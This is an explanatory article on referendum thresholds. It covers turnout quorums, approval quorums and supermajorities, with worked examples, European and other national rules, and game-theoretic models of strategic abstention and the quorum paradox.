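# Turnout quorums, supermajorities and the quorum paradox in referendums

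## What are turnout quorums, approval quorums and supermajorities?

In a referendum, citizens vote directly on a law, constitutional amendment, treaty or other public question that their representatives would otherwise settle. Under simple majority rule, a proposal passes if more people vote Yes than No, regardless of turnout. Many countries and regions add a threshold, which may be a minimum turnout, a minimum share of the whole electorate voting Yes, or a Yes share of the vote set higher than one half. A proposal that misses the threshold fails even if it wins most of the votes.

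Writers use different names for these conditions. Bulmer (2017), in *Direct Democracy*, a guide for constitution drafters published by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, uses "turnout quota" both for a minimum number of voters and for Denmark's rule that 40% of the electorate must support a constitutional change. Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, list Italy's minimum turnout under supermajorities. It is safer to identify each condition by what it requires than by its label, and a few quantities are enough to define each one.

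### Turnout and the Yes share

The electorate is everyone entitled to vote. Turnout, *T*, is the share of the electorate that votes. The Yes share, *y*, is the share of valid votes that are Yes. A simple majority means *y* > 1/2.

Multiplying the Yes share *y* by turnout *T* gives *y* × *T*, the Yes votes as a share of the whole electorate. If 320,000 people vote Yes and 100,000 vote No in an electorate of 1,000,000, turnout is 42%. The Yes share is 320,000 out of 420,000, or about 76.2%. The product is 32%, the same as dividing the 320,000 Yes votes by the electorate of 1,000,000.

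Blank ballots complicate this a little. Italy's rule for votes on repealing a law counts everyone who takes part towards turnout, but only valid votes towards the majority. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, a formal study of voting rules, therefore separate four things a voter can do: vote Yes, vote No, turn out but abstain, or stay at home. Whether an abstainer turns out matters under a minimum turnout, because a blank ballot counts towards turnout, but not under a simple majority. If another 80,000 people in the example handed in blank ballots, turnout would rise to 50% and the Yes share would stay at 76.2%. Their product would be 38.1%, although only 32% of the electorate had voted Yes. If there are blank ballots, any rule about the Yes votes of the whole electorate has to use turnout in valid votes as *T*.

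### The conditions

A **turnout quorum** *q*, also known as a participation quorum, is a minimum share of the electorate that must vote for the result to count. The proposal passes if

*y* > 1/2 and *T* ≥ *q*.

Turnout quorums are usually set at half the electorate, according to *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019). (Laws often require "more than half" where the formula uses "at least half", a difference of one voter.) Yes and No votes count equally towards the quorum. With a 50% quorum and an electorate of 1,000,000, a proposal passes with 250,001 Yes votes against 249,999 No votes, but fails with 499,999 Yes votes and none against. This makes strategic abstention possible, in which opponents stay at home to keep turnout below the quorum.

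An **approval quorum** *a* is a minimum share of the whole electorate that must vote for the change, in addition to a majority of the votes cast:

*y* > 1/2 and *y* × *T* ≥ *a*.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues report that approval quorums commonly range from 25% to 40% and are higher for some constitutional questions. Among German states, the approval quorum for constitutional amendments proposed by citizens is 25% in Bavaria, 40% in Bremen and Thuringia, and 50% in Baden-Württemberg (Egger and Magni-Berton, 2026, in *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026*).

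An approval quorum requires a Yes share that falls as turnout rises. Dividing the second condition by *T* gives *y* ≥ *a*/*T*. The proposal also needs a majority, so the Yes share it needs is the larger of 1/2 and *a*/*T*. The quorum matters only when *a*/*T* is above 1/2, that is, when turnout is below 2*a*. At or above that turnout, any majority meets the quorum. When turnout is below *a*, even a unanimous Yes vote fails.

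| Turnout | Yes share needed, 25% approval quorum | Yes share needed, 40% approval quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 60% | more than 50% | 66.7% |
| 50% | more than 50% | 80% |
| 42% | 59.5% | 95.2% |
| 30% | 83.3% | cannot pass |
| 20% | cannot pass | cannot pass |

A 25% approval quorum matters only when turnout is below 50%, and a 40% quorum only when it is below 80%. A 50% quorum, as in Baden-Württemberg, matters at any turnout below 100%. Laruelle and Valenciano call that rule an absolute majority, which requires Yes votes to exceed half of all voters, including those who stay at home. It is the same as a simple majority only if everyone votes Yes or No.

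A **supermajority** *k* is a required share of the votes cast that is above one half:

*y* ≥ *k*.

A supermajority rule requires Yes votes to make up at least a share *k* of all Yes and No votes, regardless of turnout. Equivalently, the ratio of Yes to No votes must be at least *k*/(1 − *k*). For citizen-initiated constitutional amendments, Egger and Magni-Berton report supermajorities of 55% in Colorado and 60% in Florida. A proposal needs about 1.22 Yes votes for every No vote at 55%, 1.5 at 60% and 2 at two thirds. Against 100,000 No votes, a 60% supermajority requires 150,000 Yes votes, whether the electorate is 300,000 or 30 million.

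Here is the example of 320,000 Yes votes and 100,000 No votes under each rule.

| Rule | What it requires | What the vote produced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes share above 50% | 76.2% | Passes |
| 50% turnout quorum | 500,000 voters, and a majority | 420,000 voters | Fails |
| 25% approval quorum | 250,000 Yes votes, and a majority | 320,000 Yes votes | Passes |
| 40% approval quorum | 400,000 Yes votes, and a majority | 320,000 Yes votes | Fails |
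| 60% supermajority | Yes share of at least 60% | 76.2% | Passes |

The proposal fails under both the turnout quorum and the 40% approval quorum, each time by 80,000 votes. Any 80,000 extra voters would meet the turnout quorum, and the proposal would pass even if they all voted No, because Yes would still lead by 320,000 to 180,000. To meet the approval quorum, all 80,000 would have to vote Yes.

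For some pairs of rules, one is stricter than the other whatever the result. If a proposal passes under a 50% turnout quorum, at least half the electorate voted and most of them voted Yes, so more than a quarter of the electorate voted Yes. The proposal would therefore also have passed under a 25% approval quorum. As the table shows, a proposal can pass under that approval quorum and still fail under the turnout quorum. The same is true in the example Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues use, which has an electorate of nine, a turnout quorum of four voters and an approval quorum of three Yes votes. A majority of four or more voters is at least three, so any change that passes under the turnout quorum also passes under the approval quorum. With three Yes votes and no No votes, the change passes only under the approval quorum.

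Neither a 50% turnout quorum nor a 40% approval quorum is always stricter than the other. In an electorate of a million, a proposal with 260,000 Yes votes and 250,000 No votes meets the turnout quorum but misses the approval quorum. With 420,000 Yes votes and 20,000 No votes, it meets the approval quorum but misses the turnout quorum.

A referendum can also combine thresholds. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum required turnout above 50% and a Yes share of at least 55%, according to Qvortrup and Trueblood. The German state of Saarland requires both a two-thirds supermajority and a 50% approval quorum for constitutional amendments that citizens propose. When a supermajority *k* and an approval quorum *a* apply together, the Yes share needed at turnout *T* is the larger of *k* and *a*/*T*. The approval quorum therefore matters only when turnout is below *a*/*k*, which is 75% in Saarland.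 At 60% turnout, the Yes side there needs 83.3% of the votes. Laruelle and Valenciano add that the combination makes sense only if *a* is smaller than *k*. Otherwise, any proposal that meets the approval quorum also meets the supermajority.

Two other thresholds are the double majority and the rejection quorum. A double majority requires a change to win both overall and in a majority of regions. A rejection quorum is a set number of votes against a change that defeats it, even if more people vote for it.

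### A percentage of what?

A quorum is a fraction whose denominator varies between laws, but it is usually the number of registered voters. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), by the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, defines an approval quorum relative to that number. The effect of such a quorum depends on how accurate the register is. If a register of 1,000,000 names includes 50,000 people who have died or moved away, a 50% turnout quorum still requires 500,000 voters, which is 52.6% of the 950,000 people who could vote.

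A quorum can also be based on the number of people who voted at the last election. The Commission's earlier analysis, *Referendums in Europe* (2005), reports that Latvia's turnout quorum at that time was half the number who had voted in the last parliamentary election, except for constitutional revisions. Suppose that 700,000 of the million voters in the example had voted in the last election. The quorum would be 350,000 voters, or 35% of the electorate, and the proposal that failed with 420,000 voters would pass.

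Nebraska bases its quorum on the election held on the same day. Under the constitutional text published by the Nebraska Secretary of State, an initiated measure needs a majority of the votes cast on it, and Yes votes equal to at least 35% of the total vote cast at that election. (Egger and Magni-Berton describe the 35% as a share of registered voters, which would be a much harder test.) People who vote for candidates but leave the measure blank therefore count toward that total. If 700,000 of 1,000,000 registered voters take part in the election, the measure needs at least 245,000 Yes votes, compared with 350,000 if the 35% applied to registered voters. The earlier formula still works if *T* is the share of that day's voters who vote on the measure. The 35% rule matters only when that share is below 70%.

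Turnout quorums, approval quorums and supermajorities apply to the result of a vote. The signature requirement for getting a measure onto the ballot is a separate threshold, often measured against a different total, that determines whether the vote is held.

### What stands if the vote fails

The default is the policy that stands if a vote fails to meet its threshold. Laws differ in how they word this failure. Under the Portuguese constitution, a referendum is binding only if more than half of registered electors vote, whereas Lithuania's 2002 referendum law treated a mandatory referendum as having taken place only if more than half of registered citizens took part. Either way, the Yes side does not get a binding decision. The default depends on what the vote was about.

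In a vote to adopt a change, such as a constitutional amendment, the existing law is the default. The Venice Commission distinguishes a binding vote on a fully worded draft, where a Yes enacts the text, from a vote on a question of principle, where a statute must still be passed after a Yes.

An abrogative referendum is a vote on repealing a law already in force. A yes vote is a vote for repeal, and the default is that the law stays. Italy's constitution allows repeal only if a majority of eligible voters take part and a majority of valid votes favour it. If turnout is 42%, the law stays even if three quarters of those voting choose repeal.

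A veto referendum concerns a law that parliament has passed but that has not yet taken effect. Bulmer calls it "rejective". Egger and Magni-Berton call it "suspensive" because in many places a successful petition delays the law until the vote. If the threshold applies to those who want to block the law and they miss it, the new law takes effect, so the default is not always the old policy.

Denmark has such a rule for bills put to a referendum. As Qvortrup and Trueblood quote it, the bill falls only if a majority votes against it and that majority is at least 30% of all voters. This is an approval quorum on a veto. The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary approval quorum, except that the votes to count are those against the law. Writing *v* for the share of valid votes against and *r* for the quorum, the law is blocked if

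*v* > 1/2 and *v* × *T* ≥ *r*.

To block a bill, opponents need a share of the votes equal to the larger of 1/2 and *r*/*T*, where *r* is the quorum and *T* is turnout. A 30% quorum therefore matters only when turnout is below 60%. In an electorate of one million, if 320,000 people vote against a bill and 100,000 vote for it, the opponents make up 32% of the electorate and the bill falls. If 290,000 vote against it and 100,000 vote for it, the opponents make up 29%, so the bill becomes law even though 74% of the votes were against it.

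For constitutional amendments, Denmark applies the threshold to the Yes vote instead. According to Bulmer, an amendment needs a majority of votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the electorate; otherwise, the old constitution stands. Low turnout therefore favours the existing constitution, whereas it favours the proposed law in a referendum on an ordinary bill.

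## Why do states add thresholds to majority rule?

Defenders of thresholds usually give three reasons: a result has little authority if few people voted, voters may want something different from those who stay at home, and a bare majority can do lasting harm to a minority. Each reason has some merit, but they do not all support the same rule, and the turnout quorum addresses them less well than its popularity suggests.

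### Legitimacy when few people vote

In April 2025 voters in the Marshall Islands decided on seven constitutional amendments. Six won the required two thirds of the votes, but only about 10% of registered voters took part, according to Democracy International's *Global Report 2026* (2026). At that turnout, the support of roughly 7% of registered voters was enough to change the constitution.

Another argument for thresholds is legitimacy, since an amended constitution binds everyone. People who lost a vote, or missed it, have more reason to accept the result if much of the country took part. Setting a threshold in advance also settles how much support is enough before anyone knows who will benefit. Qvortrup and Trueblood emphasize this point, citing Canada's dispute over how large a majority Quebec would need to secede, and Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. In Britain, 36% of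 eligible voters chose to leave, and politicians then argued for years about what the result meant.

Referendums tend to draw fewer people than elections. Rau, Sarkar and Stokes (2025), in *Why Is Participation Low in Referendums?*, compared 154 national referendums in 49 countries with the national election before each one. Turnout was lower in 86% of the referendums, and the average gap was 16.2 percentage points. For 28 votes in Latin America, the average gap was 15.2 points. In Mexico, fewer than one in five voters took part in a 2022 vote on recalling the president, compared with 63% at the 2018 election.

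The obvious explanation is that people care less about referendums. If so, many people who came to vote for a president or parliament should leave a referendum question on the same day blank. Rau and colleagues looked at 31 such referendums and found a median drop of only 0.4 points. They put much of the blame on political parties, which have less reason to bring out voters when no office is at stake. The problem is worst for clientelistic parties, which win support by handing out favours and have little practice in arguing about policy. Across the Latin American votes, moving from the most disciplined and policy-based party system to the least went with a 20-point fall in referendum turnout relative to elections. (That comes from a regression on 28 votes, although the pattern also held in the worldwide data. Quorum rules did not significantly predict turnout.)

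Turnout partly reflects how hard parties try to mobilise voters, so it is a doubtful measure of whether the public accepts a decision. Before Colombia's 2016 referendum on a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, the agreement's supporters in congress feared a low turnout, so they replaced a 50% turnout quorum with an approval quorum of 13%. In surveys early in the campaign, about 40% of respondents planned to vote Yes and about 20% No. By polling day the sides were level, and No won with 50.2% on a turnout of 37%. Party leaders on the Yes side described how hard it had been to get local organisers to work for a vote that brought them no jobs or favours.

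### Do turnout and margin change what people accept?

In an experiment in Norway, Arnesen and three colleagues (2019) presented people with fictional referendums on EU membership and asked whether the government should follow the result. They varied the turnout (33%, 47%, 53% or 85%), the size of the majority (51%, 55% or 70%) and whether the outcome matched the respondent's own view. The share who wanted the government to follow the result ranged from about a quarter to nearly everyone, depending on the combination. Higher turnout and larger majorities both raised that share. People who disliked the outcome were much less willing to accept it at any turnout, and they needed a larger majority to be persuaded.

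The same team then ran experiments in seven European countries and found that turnout and margin mattered in a similar way across them (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond the Ballot*). In *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, Arnesen describes surveys of 17,956 people in six countries in which respondents needed more convincing to accept an unwanted change than an unwanted status quo. Because the two papers come from closely related work, it is safer to treat them as one body of evidence.

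In March 2019 the Finnish municipality of Korsholm held an advisory referendum on merging with the city of Vasa. Turnout was 76.4%, and 61.2% voted against. About 18 months later, Karv and Strandberg (2023), in *Only losers use excuses?*, surveyed residents about how high turnout and the winning share should be before a result morally binds politicians. Some 3,100 people replied, roughly a fifth of those contacted. Supporters of the merger, who had lost, set both thresholds higher than the winners did. Which side people had taken accounted for about 9% of the variation in each set of answers. Only about 15% of the losers said that a result is never binding, yet around 40% did not regard this one as binding, despite the high turnout and a lead of 24 points. Because the survey came after the vote, it cannot show whether losing changed people's standards or whether supporters of the merger already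 had stricter ones.

People care about turnout and margin, but they also seem to choose thresholds partly to suit their side, which is a decent argument for setting any threshold before the campaign starts. The research doesn't establish a particular figure, however, and none of these experiments tested a legal threshold. Arnesen noted that quorum rules would need a separate study. High turnout may help the losers accept a result, whereas a quorum turns a low-turnout Yes into a defeat and gives Yes voters a grievance. In August 2025, 74.2% of voters in Taiwan supported running the Maanshan nuclear plant, but the proposal failed because turnout was 29.5% and the Yes votes fell short of a quarter of the electorate.

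### What does a result say about people who stayed at home?

The representativeness argument for thresholds is that a referendum decides for the whole electorate, but voters are self-selected, so a keen minority may be able to pass something that most people oppose. If voters were a random sample, even a 10% turnout in a sizeable country would reflect public opinion more accurately than a poll does.

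How serious this is depends on turnout and on the size of the majority together. As before, *T* is turnout and *y* is the Yes share. Let *n* be the share of non-voters who favour the change. Support in the whole electorate is *y* × *T* + *n* × (1 − *T*), and this exceeds one half only if

*n* > (1/2 − *y* × *T*) / (1 − *T*).

If turnout is 30% and 60% of voters choose Yes, Yes voters make up 18% of the electorate. For half the electorate to favour the change, another 32% must come from the 70% who didn't vote, so about 45.7% of non-voters must favour it. Support among non-voters can therefore be up to 14.3 points lower than among voters before the result stops reflecting the majority. In general, this margin is (*y* − 1/2) / (1 − *T*), where *y* is the Yes share and *T* is turnout, and it grows with both.

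| Vote | Turnout | Yes share | Non-voters who must favour the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands 2025, an amendment with 70% Yes | 10% | 70% | 47.8% | Passed |
| Narrow Yes under a 50% turnout quorum | 50% | 51% | 49.0% | Passes |
| Taiwan 2025, nuclear plant | 29.5% | 74.2% | 39.9% | Failed |
| Lithuania 2024, dual citizenship | 58.3% | 74.5% | 15.8% | Failed |

The referendums in the table that failed have stronger claims to majority support than those that passed. In Lithuania, Democracy International reports, 43.4% of registered voters voted Yes, but the law required half. Dividing that figure by the Yes share of the vote gives the turnout in the table. The change would have had majority support if even one non-voter in six agreed with it. Under a 50% turnout quorum, a measure can pass with 51% of the vote even though we would know almost nothing about the views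 of the half of the electorate that didn't vote. Only a rule like Lithuania's, which requires Yes votes from half the electorate, rules out the possibility that non-voters would have reversed the result, and it does so by counting all of them as opposed.

Leininger's dissertation on direct democracy compared Swiss referendum results with public opinion, using post-referendum surveys that included non-voters. People of higher social and economic status tend to vote more, but the outcomes were representative more often than not, and only slightly more so when turnout was higher. Democracy International summarises a study by Sciarini and Walder of 300 Swiss votes in which less educated voters gave the government's position less support, especially on immigration, asylum and foreign policy. If less educated people also vote less, low turnout would distort results most on those subjects.

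More worryingly, Rau and colleagues found that in nearly half of the referendum questions they studied, the shortfall in turnout was larger than the margin of the result. Extra voters could therefore have reversed those outcomes, but the finding doesn't show that they would have. Suppose 52% vote Yes on a turnout of 50%, and a further 16.2% of the electorate would have voted in an election. At least 56% of those missing voters would have had to vote No to defeat the proposal.

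A threshold on the Yes side can stop a change that most people oppose, but it cannot help when a change that most people want loses because its supporters stay at home. Rau and colleagues think this is part of what happened in Colombia, where no quorum could have helped.

### Do thresholds protect minorities?

The case for protecting minorities is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse and the same people would keep losing. A religious or linguistic minority that loses a vote on secession cannot count on the next election to reverse it. If the proposal needs broad support, its supporters have a reason to win over some of the people it would harm. This is mainly an argument for supermajorities, which measure agreement, and double majorities, which measure its spread across regions.

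A turnout quorum can be met even when a large minority boycotts the vote. In 1973 almost 99% of the Nationalist community in Northern Ireland refused to take part in a referendum, and Qvortrup and Trueblood cite the boycott as a reason to look at abstention when judging a result. But if a minority making up 35% of the electorate stays away entirely and 80% of everyone else votes, turnout is 52%, enough for a 50% quorum. If the minority votes No instead, it helps the majority reach the quorum. Moldova's 2024 referendum on writing EU membership into the constitution comfortably met its one-third turnout requirement and passed with 50.35% of the vote, a lead of roughly 10,000 votes, despite strong resistance in the region of Gagauzia.

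It also matters who benefits from the default. In June 2025 Italians voted on halving, from ten years to five, the period that non-EU nationals must live in the country before they can apply for citizenship. Most of those voting were in favour, but turnout was only about 30%, so the ten-year rule stayed. The people most affected could not vote at all. (Without the quorum, opponents might have turned out and won anyway.)

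Anna Krämling has tested the question more broadly, using more than 500 referendums in European democracies. In *Interview on "Tyranny of the Majority?"*, with Budrich, the publisher of her book on the subject, she reports that measures put to a vote more often helped oppressed groups than harmed them, with exceptions including LGBTQ+ people and residents without citizenship. Votes with no threshold were more likely to help such groups and less likely to harm them. This correlation runs against the claim that thresholds protect minorities in general, although countries with thresholds may differ in other ways. Krämling proposes that courts review measures before a vote and that laws keep fundamental rights off the ballot.

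Thresholds are weakest against a government that controls the count. Guinea's military rulers reported 89.4% support and 86.4% turnout for a new constitution in 2025, although nearly all the major parties had called for a boycott. Those figures would clear almost any threshold. Where voting is free, an ordinary majority can sometimes be enough to check those in power. In Niue in 2024, 71% voted against letting the sitting parliament extend its term.

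### Which European states use which rule?

The Venice Commission listed Europe's turnout quorums in 2005. Bulgaria, Croatia, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Russia and what is now North Macedonia required half the electorate to vote in at least some referendums, and Azerbaijan required a quarter. That list is too old to be a guide to present law. A later account for Moldova appears in *Republic of Moldova*, an opinion on a draft electoral code by the Venice Commission and ODIHR, the election and human rights office of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) describes Italy's rule as it applied in 2025.

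| State | Type of vote | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Repeal of a law | Turnout quorum of half the electorate | Labud and colleagues, 2025 vote |
| Portugal | National referendum | Turnout above half, or the result is not binding | Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023 |
| Moldova | Constitutional, legislative or local | Turnout quorum of one third; also an approval quorum of half of registered voters on sovereignty and form of government | Venice Commission and ODIHR |
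| Lithuania | Constitutional ban on dual citizenship | Approval quorum of half of registered voters | Democracy International, 2024 vote |
| Denmark | Constitutional amendment | Approval quorum of 40% | Bulmer, 2017 |
| Denmark | Veto of a bill | Approval quorum on a veto of 30% | Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023 |
| Slovenia | Veto of a new law | Approval quorum on a veto of 20% | Democracy International, 2025 vote |
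| Switzerland | Constitutional amendment | Double majority of voters and cantons | Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023 |
| Switzerland | Ordinary law | Simple majority | Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023 |

Swiss voters approved a law on electronic identity in 2025 with 50.4% of the vote, and no threshold beyond a simple majority applied. Elsewhere, low turnout still invalidates votes fairly often. Democracy International mentions Hungary and Poland among the cases from 2022 and 2023.

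### The Venice Commission's advice and its critics

In its non-binding 2022 code, the Venice Commission advises against both turnout quorums and approval quorums. It accepts an approval quorum or a supermajority for questions of "fundamental constitutional significance", but wants states to use this exception rarely, for example for a move from federal to centralised government or, where the constitution allows it, for secession. It also accepts double majorities in federal and regional states.

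The Venice Commission objects to turnout quorums mainly because they reward opponents for staying at home. Suppose 48% of the electorate supports a proposal, 5% opposes it and 47% does not intend to vote. Under a 50% quorum, the opponents lose heavily if they vote, because turnout reaches 53%. If they stay at home, turnout is 48% and the proposal fails. The Commission adds that turnout is likely to fall further if opponents drop out of the campaign, and that weak opposition makes it tempting to falsify the turnout figure.

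It sees the same risk of falsification with approval quorums, and warns that a high one can make change excessively difficult. A clear majority of voters may then feel that the rule has denied them a victory. In Lithuania, for example, a 2019 referendum failed although 73% had voted Yes, and the 2024 vote failed in the same way. After the 2024 vote, the leaders of parliament proposed an ordinary law to let Lithuanians with citizenship of an EU or NATO country keep their Lithuanian nationality.

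Qvortrup and Trueblood wrote their defence against an earlier version of the code, in which the Commission complained that a turnout quorum treats abstainers as No voters. They reply that a proposal that fails for lack of turnout has a different political meaning from one that voters reject, and that on a binding constitutional question it is right to ask whether it had enough active support. The 2022 code no longer relies on that complaint, and their reply does not answer the newer objection about incentives. Turnout also doesn't measure active support, because it includes No votes, and an approval quorum comes much closer to doing so.

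They have a better answer to the worry that thresholds frustrate majorities. A society can cope with a majority that misses a known threshold, they argue, as British Columbia did in 2005, when 57% voted for electoral reform but the law required 60%. They consider a quarrel after the vote over what counts as a majority more dangerous. They also doubt that special requirements block many proposals. Of 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015, 228 failed, but only nine because of the double majority. However, these figures cover only double majorities. Quorums have defeated proposals that won about three quarters of the vote, as in Taiwan and Lithuania.

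The two sides partly agree. Qvortrup and Trueblood defend thresholds only for binding referendums on constitutional questions, and the Commission also accepts special requirements for the most serious of these. They still disagree about turnout quorums, and whether a quorum is justified depends largely on how often opponents deliberately stay at home.

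## How can a turnout quorum lower turnout?

Suppose nine people may vote on a proposal, and the result counts only if at least four of them do. You oppose the proposal, and you expect only three others to vote, two Yes and one No. If you stay at home, turnout is three and the existing policy stands. If you vote No, turnout reaches four and the vote is tied. If a coin toss settles ties, your No vote has raised the proposal's chance of passing from zero to 50%.

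Your No vote would hurt your side even more if the other three voters all chose Yes, because the proposal would then pass outright, three to one. Supporters have the opposite incentive. If two Yes votes and one No vote are already expected, a third Yes vote ensures that the proposal passes when it would otherwise certainly fail. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues use this nine-person electorate to show how a quorum changes the value of a vote.

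Your No vote can do harm only if exactly three other people vote. If four or more do, they meet the quorum without you, and your vote helps if the sides are level or Yes is one ahead. Whether you should vote therefore depends on how popular you think the proposal is. Suppose each of the other eight people has an even chance of voting. Your No vote improves the existing policy's chances by about 4 percentage points if those who vote are equally likely to choose Yes or No, but reduces them by about 10 points if each has a four-in-five chance of choosing Yes.

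So strategic abstention appeals mostly to people who expect to lose. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008) reach the same conclusion in *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*. In their model of an individual's decision to vote, opponents who expect to be in the minority abstain. They also found that a turnout quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points in referendums held in today's EU countries between 1970 and 2007.

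### The no-show paradox

A campaign can face the same problem as the single voter. In the earlier example, with an electorate of 1,000,000, the proposal failed because turnout was too low, and extra No votes would have let it pass. Only the number of No votes changes in the table below.

| No votes, against 320,000 Yes votes | Turnout | Yes share | Outcome under a 50% turnout quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
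| 100,000 | 42% | 76.2% | Fails for lack of turnout |
| 190,000 | 51% | 62.7% | Passes |
| 300,000 | 62% | 51.6% | Passes |
| 330,000 | 65% | 49.2% | Fails because No has more votes |

The proposal passes with any number of No votes from 180,000 to 319,999. Opponents who cannot reach 320,000 would therefore rather keep the No vote below 180,000. Under a 50% quorum, a range like this exists whenever Yes votes make up between 25% and 50% of the electorate. Below 25%, if enough opponents vote to meet the quorum, they also outnumber the Yes voters. At 50% or above, Yes votes alone meet the quorum, so a boycott cannot block the proposal.

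This is the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by staying at home than by voting for the side they prefer. It is better known from elections with three or more candidates, where some ranked voting systems can produce it. *The voter who wasn't there* (Côrte-Real and Pereira, 2004) identified it in yes/no votes and traced it to turnout and quorum conditions. Simple majority rule avoids the problem because an extra No vote can never help the Yes side.

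This situation arose quite often in Oregon, which introduced a 50% turnout quorum for local property tax measures in 1997. (Oregon calls the rule a double majority, although it has nothing to do with regions.) *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) cites a study for the League of Oregon Cities that covered 1,117 measures. The quorum alone defeated 141 of them, and four fifths of those had a turnout above 40%. About half of the 141 would have passed if just enough extra voters had turned out to meet the quorum and all of them had voted No. The count doesn't show how many opponents stayed away on purpose, but in those roughly 70 votes, staying away helped their side more than voting No would have.

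Part of the difficulty is deciding what an abstention means. In the 2002 working paper version of their article, Côrte-Real and Pereira show that when people may abstain, no voting rule can guarantee a representative result without assumptions about what the abstainers want. They advise lawmakers to choose an assumption deliberately and derive the rule from it. A turnout quorum is hard to justify with any sensible assumption, because opponents can help defeat a change by staying home and can help it pass by voting No, since their votes count towards the quorum.

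*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) makes the natural assumption that people who haven't voted resemble those who have. It studies a vote that stays open for a fixed period while votes arrive at random. A planner wants to follow the majority of the whole electorate but also to avoid delay, and can either decide now or wait for more votes. The lead the planner needs before acting depends on how many people have voted, so a kind of quorum follows from statistics alone. However, the required lead falls to zero at the deadline, when a plain majority decides. This supports a quorum for closing a vote early, but not for cancelling a vote that has run its full course. The model also takes participation as given, so nobody in it stays at home to keep turnout below the quorum. If opponents do that, nonvoters will be more hostile to the proposal than voters,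 contrary to the paper's assumption.

### Two parties and a quorum

In a large electorate, one person's vote will almost never decide whether a quorum is met, but a party or campaign group can bring out many thousands of voters or choose not to. Herrera and Mattozzi therefore model a referendum as a contest between two parties, one in favour of reform and one in favour of the status quo.

A share *w* of the electorate supports reform, and everyone else supports the status quo. The reform party and the status quo party don't know *w* and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The reform party spends *R* and the status quo party spends *S* on getting their own supporters to the polls, each without knowing what the other spends.

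Voting takes some effort, more for some people than for others. A party that spends *x* brings out a share *m*(*x*) of its supporters. This share rises with spending, but each extra unit brings out fewer people than the last. With no spending nobody votes, so *m*(0) = 0. Yes votes make up *w* × *m*(*R*) of the electorate, and No votes make up (1 − *w*) × *m*(*S*). Reform passes if Yes votes outnumber No votes and the two together reach the quorum *q*.

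Winning is worth *B* to either party. If *P* is the probability that reform passes, the reform party's expected payoff is *B* × *P* − *R*, and the status quo party's is *B* × (1 − *P*) − *S*. The model predicts a pair of spending levels at which neither party would gain by changing its own.

Herrera and Mattozzi's example sets *B* = 4 and *m*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*). Without a quorum, reform passes if *w* × *m*(*R*) is greater than (1 − *w*) × *m*(*S*), which has a probability of

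*P* = *m*(*R*) / (*m*(*R*) + *m*(*S*)).

The parties are in the same position, so they spend the same amount. More spending stops being worth its cost once each party spends about 0.69, which gets half of each side's supporters to vote. Turnout is therefore 50% whatever the value of *w*, and the side with more supporters wins. Reform passes with probability 0.50, and each party's expected payoff is 4 × 0.50 − 0.69 = 1.31.

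Now suppose there is a quorum, *q*, and the reform party still spends 0.69. If the status quo party spends nothing, its supporters stay at home and half of the reform supporters vote, so turnout is *w*/2. That falls short of the quorum whenever *w* is below 2*q*, which has a probability of 2*q*. The status quo party's expected payoff is therefore 4 × 2*q*, or 8*q*. This is more than the 1.31 it would get by campaigning once the quorum is above about 16.3%, even though turnout would be 50% if both parties campaigned.

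The reform party then has to adjust. With only its own supporters voting, reform passes if *w* × *m*(*R*) is at least *q*, so

*P* = 1 − *q*/*m*(*R*).

The reform party spends more than before, because it now has to reach the quorum alone. The higher the quorum, the more it spends, until its chances no longer justify the cost and it gives up too.

| Quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Probability that reform passes |
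|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 0.43 |
| Above 49.1% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Between 16.3% and 16.6%, no pair of fixed spending levels is stable. If the status quo party stays out, the reform party spends more, which makes it worthwhile for the status quo party to campaign again. In Herrera and Mattozzi's solution, the status quo party campaigns some of the time and stays out the rest.

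### The quorum paradox

Expected turnout is 35% with a 40% quorum, but would have been 50% without one. This is the quorum paradox, in which expected turnout would exceed the quorum only if there were no quorum. A legislature that chose 40% to make sure people cared enough about the issue would see a low turnout and might conclude that they didn't. With the quorum, the reform party brings out 70% of its supporters instead of 50%, but this doesn't make up for the other side's supporters all not voting.

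A 25% quorum also reduces turnout, from 50% to 31%, but this isn't the quorum paradox because turnout stays above the quorum. Surprisingly, the proposal is more likely to pass than under simple majority rule. The reform party brings out 62% of its supporters, which is enough to reach the quorum if more than 40.5% of the electorate favours reform. Reform then passes even if most people oppose it. Status quo bias, the extra chance a rule gives the existing policy compared with a simple majority vote, is therefore negative in this case.

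The status quo party does nothing because the quorum gives it a chance of winning without campaigning. Responding with its best campaign would raise that chance from about 40% to 45% but cost 0.69, so its expected payoff would be 1.10, compared with 1.62 for doing nothing. (Herrera and Mattozzi write that the party's expected payoff is below 1.3 at a 25% quorum, but their formula gives 1.62.)

These two effects depend on each other. If only reform supporters vote, expected turnout is *m*(*R*)/2, because on average half the electorate supports reform. The probability that reform passes is 1 − *q*/*m*(*R*). An early draft of Herrera and Mattozzi's *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* notes that reform is therefore more likely to pass than to fail exactly when expected turnout is above the quorum. In the example, the dividing line is a quorum of one third. A quorum between about 17% and one third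 helps reform, while a quorum between one third and one half produces the quorum paradox.

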